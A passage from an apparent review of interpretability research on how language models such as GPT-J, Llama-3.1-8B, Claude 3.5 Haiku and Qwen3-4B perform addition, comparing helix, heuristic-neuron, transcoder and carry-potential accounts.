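| 94 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 90 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |

The short periods fix the last digit, so they rule out 94 but give 85 the maximum score. Only the period of 100 separates 85 from 95, and only by a small margin. The answer 195 is one full turn away and also scores 4, so a model needs the linear term or a longer period to exclude it. Many of GPT-J's neurons affect the logits with a period of 200, which Kantamneni and Tegmark think may separate answers below 100 from those above.

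GPT-J's mistakes are consistent with this view. When it gives a wrong number, the number is 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. The researchers found that these errors were not especially associated with ones digits that add up to more than 10, which suggests that a failure to carry does not explain the answers that are 10 too low. They suspect that the model goes wrong when it converts the summed helix into an answer.

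A model that has a linear term can still benefit from circles, because they are less sensitive to noise. Kantamneni and Tegmark tried adding numbers along the best straight line through GPT-J's number representations. The line fitted almost perfectly (R² = 0.997), but for answers below 100 this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. Small deviations from the line can turn 95 into 94. On a circle with a short period, neighbouring numbers are far apart, so the same noise causes fewer errors.

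### Tests of the helix in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching to find out whether GPT-J uses the helix. In sums with the wrong first number, they patched in either the activation for the right number or an approximation of it, and measured how far the correct answer's logit rose. They averaged over 100 pairs of prompts and report the best layer for each method:

| Inserted activation | Rise in the correct logit |
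|---|---|
| Full activation | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the linear term | 6.83 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | 6.13 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 |

The helix recovers 86% of the full effect, more than PCA with the same number of dimensions. PCA finds the directions in which the activations vary most, so the helix's nine values capture information that matters for addition, not merely the largest differences between activations. Leaving out the linear term reduces the effect only slightly, so the circles account for most of it. The helix also works for numbers left out of the fit, and it fails when the researchers shuffle the numbers before fitting, so the formula can't fit just any data.

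Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the computation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of the two numbers to the last token. MLPs 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a+b, and MLPs 19 to 27 use that helix to raise the logit of the answer. Twenty of the 448 attention heads account for 83.9% of the heads' combined effect. Eleven of these mainly move the original helices, 5 send the a+b helix to the output, and 4 do both. The MLPs matter more than the heads in GPT-J, whereas attention played the larger part in determining the last digit in the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL.

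Several measurements support dividing the MLPs into two groups. The a+b helix describes the outputs of MLPs 14 to 18 increasingly well, and these outputs affect the logits mainly through later layers. From layer 19, more of the effect on the logits is direct. The researchers also examined 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total. The model can solve 80% of the prompts with these neurons intact and all others held at their average values. The researchers approximated each neuron's input by a formula with linear terms and waves in a, b and a+b, using the same four periods. Replacing the real inputs with these approximations kept about 75% of the performance. Waves in a and b dominate in the earlier group of MLPs, while waves in a+b dominate in the later group.

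### What remains unexplained

Kantamneni and Tegmark call this process the Clock algorithm, but they only hypothesise that GPT-J uses the trigonometric identities, and they never isolated the step in which it would multiply sines and cosines. The a+b helix does not establish that GPT-J uses these identities, because a model that found the sum another way, such as with a lookup table, could still represent the result as a helix. The experiments also do not distinguish the Clock from the Pizza method, which ends with a point at the same summed angle.

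The case is weaker still for Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models. It represents the input numbers as helices, but inserting an a+b helix at the last token has less effect than in GPT-J or Pythia. The researchers suggest that Llama's more complex MLPs, which multiply two signals, may allow other methods. They also note that Nikankin and colleagues found neurons in Llama3-8B with patterns unlike those in GPT-J. Periodic structure does matter for addition in Llama, where Feucht and colleagues identified 28 addition neurons and grouped them by period. *Close enough?* (2026) also describes later work that found wave-like number representations across model families and could predict a model's accuracy from how closely its output representation followed these waves. These findings are stronger evidence for the representation than for any particular method of adding with it.

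Even in GPT-J, the helix is an incomplete description of numbers. In the same patching test, it did better than PCA for subtracting 23 and for deciding whether a number is even or odd. It did worse for dividing by 5 and discarding the remainder (4.55 against 5.24), multiplying by 1.5 (5.16 against 6.65) and solving x − a = 0 for x (4.56 against 4.77). Solving x − a = 0 only requires repeating a, so GPT-J probably represents numbers with some structure that the helix's nine values leave out.

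## Where the accounts agree and where they conflict

Anthropic studied transcoder features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Nikankin and colleagues studied neurons in Llama3-8B, and Kantamneni and Tegmark studied the geometry of the residual stream, mainly in GPT-J. The same mechanism could look different under each method, or the models could add differently. Work from 2026 applies several of the methods to one model, Llama-3.1-8B, which makes these possibilities easier to tell apart.

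### The same parts under different names

Ameisen and colleagues compared their features with both of the other accounts, and say the features broadly agree with the bag of heuristics. Their "add" features correspond to neurons that respond to one of the numbers being added, and their sum features to neurons that respond to the result. Several features also act directly on the output, as heuristic neurons do. For example, the _6 + _9 features raise the logits of numbers ending in 5.

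They also describe their features as essentially high- and low-precision versions of the Clock method, in which the model adds on each circle separately and combines the results at the end. A circle with a short period gives the exact last digit and one with a long period gives the approximate size, much as Haiku's paths do.

However, some important features in Haiku respond to numbers that start with fixed digits, such as 9_ or 95_, and Ameisen and colleagues say that these have no Fourier description. The helix's short periods can't distinguish the nineties from the eighties, and its other terms, a straight line and a wave of period 100, change too smoothly to mark a sharp boundary between 89 and 90. But enough waves can describe any pattern over 100 numbers, so the objection applies to the helix's small set of periods and not to Fourier features in general.

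Feucht and colleagues (May 2026) found a longer list of periods in Llama-3.1-8B (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100) and traced them to individual neurons. They first searched the residual stream for a small set of directions that carries the sum, meaning that copying only this part of an activation from one run to another changes the answer to match. They then looked in layer 18 for neurons whose output vectors point largely along these directions. Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's MLP, passed their threshold.

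When these 28 neurons were set to zero, accuracy on sums of numbers from 1 to 100 fell from 95% to 24%. When all the other neurons in the layer were set to zero instead, accuracy was 86%. The 28 neurons form groups that fire with different periods, and each group writes to the directions that encode its own period. For a given sum, the output vectors in a group add up to a vector whose angle encodes the sum's position within that period.

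All three vocabularies fit these two neurons. One fires when an even number is added to an odd one, and the other fires only when both numbers are even. Nikankin and colleagues would classify both as remainder rules. The second also resembles one of Anthropic's lookup-table features, because it detects a pair of properties and ignores other pairs with an even sum, such as two odd numbers. In Fourier terms, both have a period of 2. When Feucht and colleagues removed only these two neurons, probability shifted from the right answer to neighbouring numbers.

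The Fourier description explains more than a list of rules does, because it predicts how the neurons' outputs combine. But the experiment covers only one layer of one model and left the other layers intact. When the researchers kept only the 28 selected neurons in layer 18, most of the drop in accuracy came from sums of two large numbers, so their selection threshold probably excluded some neurons with long periods.

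### Transcoder features and the neurons behind them

If heuristic neurons and transcoder features are the same parts, individual features should match individual neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026) tested this. The paper calls a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if the directions it reads from and writes to both closely match those of one neuron. In several open models, these features account for about half of all feature activity in the later layers.

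For arithmetic, they examined three transcoders trained on layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B and selected features with the same test used to find the 28 neurons. Most of the selected features duplicated those neurons. In the transcoder they studied most closely, they selected 87 features, 63 of which wrote in nearly the same direction as one of the neurons. On a grid of all sums, the activity of these 63 features correlated with that of the matching neurons at 0.78 on average.

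| Removed from layer 18 | Addition accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| The 63 neuron-like features | 75.2% |
| The other 24 features | no noticeable change |

Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the 24 poorly matched features as artifacts of incomplete training, but the figures don't entirely support this. Removing the neuron-like features causes a 19-point drop, while removing both groups causes a 64-point drop, so the remaining features seem to make up for much of the loss when the neuron-like ones are missing. Still, the result strongly supports the view that a transcoder and a neuron study find largely the same units in this layer.

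These transcoders each imitate a single layer, whereas Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied two open cross-layer transcoders, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and found that features which write more to later layers tend to resemble neurons less (correlations from −0.59 to −0.93). They take this as a sign that the cross-layer connections may not reflect the original model's computation, but call the evidence preliminary.

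*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) gives a possible reason. In a small logical network with a known mechanism, a cross-layer transcoder reproduced the network's behaviour but hid the intermediate steps, replacing a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts. Common penalties on the number of active features encourage such shortcuts because one feature can write to several layers at once.

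Ameisen and colleagues had acknowledged this risk but accepted it because the average path from input to output in their graphs is 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders, compared with 3.7 with single-layer ones. For addition, they also have evidence from interventions in Haiku itself, which changed the last digit and the rough size separately. A bias towards shortcuts would tend to hide steps, so it casts more doubt on the apparent absence of a carry than on the two paths.

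### What "algorithm" means

Part of the disagreement over algorithms and heuristics is about what "algorithm" means. Nikankin and colleagues reserve the word for a single general procedure, and Ameisen and colleagues similarly describe several intermediate heuristics instead of a coherent program with one confident output. Kantamneni and Tegmark call a combination of partial results from several circles an algorithm. A set of neurons that together cover every remainder after division by 5 could therefore count as a group of heuristics or as one component of the Clock.

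The factual question is whether the rules work independently or as coordinated sets. The different views lead to different expectations, with the column method included for comparison:

| Mechanism | Expected mistakes | Numbers outside the familiar range |
|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | Depend on which rules cover the problem | Fail where the rules don't apply |
| Added angles | Whole periods, such as 10 or 100 | Last digit right, size wrong |
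| Column addition | Missed or extra carries | Work at any length |

GPT-J's frequent errors of exactly 10, which showed no special link to carrying, fit the second row best. Llama-3.1-8B showed something similar when Feucht and colleagues inserted an internal sum of 14 from another kind of question into an addition prompt. The probabilities of both 14 and 114 rose. These numbers differ by 100, so they have the same positions on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The model therefore couldn't distinguish them by those positions, whether its longest period is 100 or 50.

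Heuristics could also explain such errors. If the neurons for the last digit are reliable and those for the range are weak, the answer will again be wrong by a multiple of 10. Nikankin and colleagues found that the problems the model got wrong did not lack matching neurons, but this counts only against the simplest version of their view, in which the model fails because no rule covers the problem. The groups in layer 18 are better evidence of coordination, because their outputs combine into the angle of the sum.

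Evidence about unfamiliar numbers is less informative. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 100% accurate on one- and two-digit numbers, 99.7% accurate on three-digit numbers, and between 93% and 96% accurate on four- to six-digit numbers. Llama 3 reads and writes longer numbers in several tokens, so these results show that it can add numbers longer than a single token, but not that it uses the same mechanism to do so. Yan also cites tests in which models that were good at ordinary addition did poorly with unfamiliar symbols. Any mechanism that depends on learned representations of number tokens could fail these tests, whether it uses rules or angles.

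### Whether a lookup step is necessary

Anthropic's argument for a lookup step, the parallelogram constraint, applies only to units that add their inputs and then apply a threshold. Ameisen and colleagues describe both Haiku's neurons and their transcoder's features this way. Llama's neurons are gated, meaning each one computes two weighted sums, passes one of them (the gate) through a smooth function, and multiplies the result by the other sum.

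The following derivation is original and does not come from any of these papers. Suppose that both weighted sums can read the total s = a + b from linear representations of the two numbers, and that a gated neuron multiplies s − 4.5 by 5.5 − s:

| Sum s | s − 4.5 | 5.5 − s | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.5 | 2.5 | −3.75 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.75 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.75 |
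| 7 | 2.5 | −1.5 | −3.75 |

For whole numbers, the product is positive only when s = 5. This makes it positive for 1+4 and 2+3 but negative for 1+3 and 2+4. The parallelogram constraint rules out this pattern for an ordinary unit, whose input only adds separate contributions from a and b. The gated neuron can produce it because the expanded product also contains the term −2ab. Llama's smooth function, SiLU, keeps the sign of its input, so the signs in the last column stay the same. A gated neuron can therefore detect a particular sum without a lookup step.

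This proves that the mechanism is possible, not that Llama uses it. For other sums, the neuron writes in the opposite direction, and its output at s = 10 would be about a hundred times as strong as at s = 5. Other neurons would have to cancel this. The neuron also needs an accurate value of s, since an error of more than 0.5 would change the sign of its output. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that adding numbers along a straight line was too imprecise.

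Multiplying waves may be more practical. If the gate reads cos(wa) and the other weighted sum reads cos(wb), their product is one of the terms in the trigonometric identity behind the Clock. Feucht and colleagues found that about 17 of the 28 neurons read one input through the gate and the other through the second weighted sum when Llama answered questions about months, weekdays and hours. One of these neurons multiplies a signal for hours that are multiples of five by a signal for adding a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. The Clock requires this kind of product, but the neuron also works like an entry in a lookup table. For plain addition, all 28 neurons read both numbers through both sums, so there is weaker evidence that each sum handles a different number.

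The derivation also shows how a transcoder could give a misleading picture of a gated model. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that a gated neuron with high activation responds to roughly one direction, the sum or the difference of its two sets of weights, and a transcoder feature can imitate this. In the example above, however, the two weighted sums add up to 1 for every s, so a feature that read only their sum would carry no information about the answer. A transcoder trained on a gated model might therefore represent a direct sum detector as a set of lookup features, because the transcoder's own units obey the parallelogram constraint.

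### Months on a circle and sums in base 10

Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by first adding 6 and 8 to get 14, using periods suited to base 10, and then converting 14 to February. The model represents the months as points on a circle, so it could instead add modulo 12 by moving half a turn around that circle.

They tested this by copying the part of the activation that carries the answer between different kinds of prompt. When they copied it from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered February. When they copied it from the August question into an addition prompt, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114. Month questions with the same answer but different sums gave different numbers. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but the model still represented them differently at this stage.

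Even when Llama got the month wrong, copying the activation into an addition prompt gave the correct sum in 63% of cases. For "twenty months after October", it could compute 30 but fail to convert it to June. The researchers repeated their search for addition neurons on questions about dates and times and found 16 for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All but one of these are among the 28 that add ordinary numbers. The circle for the answer does not appear at the last token until around layers 22 to 25, well after the addition in layer 18.

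A circular representation therefore does not prove that a model computes by moving around that circle, and the same caution applies to GPT-J's helix for a+b. Periodic features can still affect the answer, but in this case they are the features for numbers, not months. The researchers trained linear probes on ordinary addition prompts to read waves with base-10 periods, then used the probes to change the sum in questions about months. The answers changed as predicted, although the researchers had to make the waves ten times as strong as usual.

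### Longer sums and carries

All three main accounts cover the addition of two numbers, with an answer that the model outputs as one token. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers a harder case, in which Qwen3-4B adds three 10-digit numbers. This model writes the answer one digit at a time from left to right, so it must allow for a carry before it has written the digits that produce it.

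Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates a continuous "carry potential" and rounds it down. To calculate this quantity for a given digit, one adds up each column to its right, then divides the nearest column's total by 10, the next by 100, and so on:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

For the hundreds digit of 123+392+136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the ones column to 11, so Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives a carry of 1. The hundreds column adds up to 5, and the carry makes it 6, which is the hundreds digit of the correct answer, 651.

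If the model's estimate of Φ is slightly noisy, the model should make most of its mistakes when Φ is close to a whole number. At 1.98 or 2.02, a small error can change the carry, while at 1.5 it makes no difference. Across 10,000 problems, errors where a digit was off by one followed this pattern. A noise level of about 0.05 gave a curve that explained 80% of the variation in the error rate.

The researchers also pushed activations in the last layer along a direction from a lower carry to a higher one. In the case they tested, pushes of about 0.1 to 0.3 changed wrong answers near a threshold, while stable correct answers needed about 0.5 to change. In another test, they combined a probe for the column's last digit with a probe for the carry potential to correct the model's output. Accuracy per digit was 86.7%. It rose to 96.0% when they supplied the true carry but only to 90.5% with the true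 column total, so the carry seems to be the main source of error.

This resembles Haiku's method, because both combine an exact last digit with an approximate quantity. But the two would fail on different problems. Haiku's size estimate can be off by almost 5 whatever the ones digits are. Under the carry model, 36+64 is more likely to fail than 36+59, because its ones digits give a potential of exactly 1 rather than 1.5. The difference may come from the tokens, since Haiku outputs a two-digit answer whole and Qwen outputs each digit separately.

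Wen and colleagues relied mostly on probes and two-dimensional maps of the last layer. Their steering experiment shows that a carry-like direction affects the output, but they did not locate the circuit that computes the carry potential.

Yan also used mainly linear probes to trace the computation through the layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For sums of three-digit numbers, probes could detect carries from the ones, tens and hundreds columns with nearly perfect accuracy by about layer 19. They could identify the sum at about the same depth, close to the layer where Feucht and colleagues located addition in Llama-3.1-8B. Probes for the separate digits of the answer became reliable only after about layer 28. The correct answer first became the model's top prediction between layers 23 and 31.

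This order doesn't look like column addition, which needs the carries before the total and produces the digits one by one. The evidence is limited, however, because the sums came in runs of ten, such as 500 to 509, so identifying them mostly meant telling last digits apart. A probe can also detect a carry that the model never uses, because the two numbers and their sum together determine it. Yan notes that the methods show correlation, not causation.

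Results from an older model give some support to the idea that models estimate the size of a sum before finding the exact answer. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) converted the intermediate activations of GPT-NeoX-20B into predictions. For larger sums, up to 520, predictions after attention came close to the right size around layer 28. The exact answer emerged around layers 35 to 40 and became the top prediction only at the end, in layer 44. The model solved two-number problems well but got at most 12% right when it had to add or subtract three numbers in one pass. In 62% of the three-number problems, at most one of the numbers appeared as the top prediction after attention at the last token, so the failure may begin before the model does any adding.
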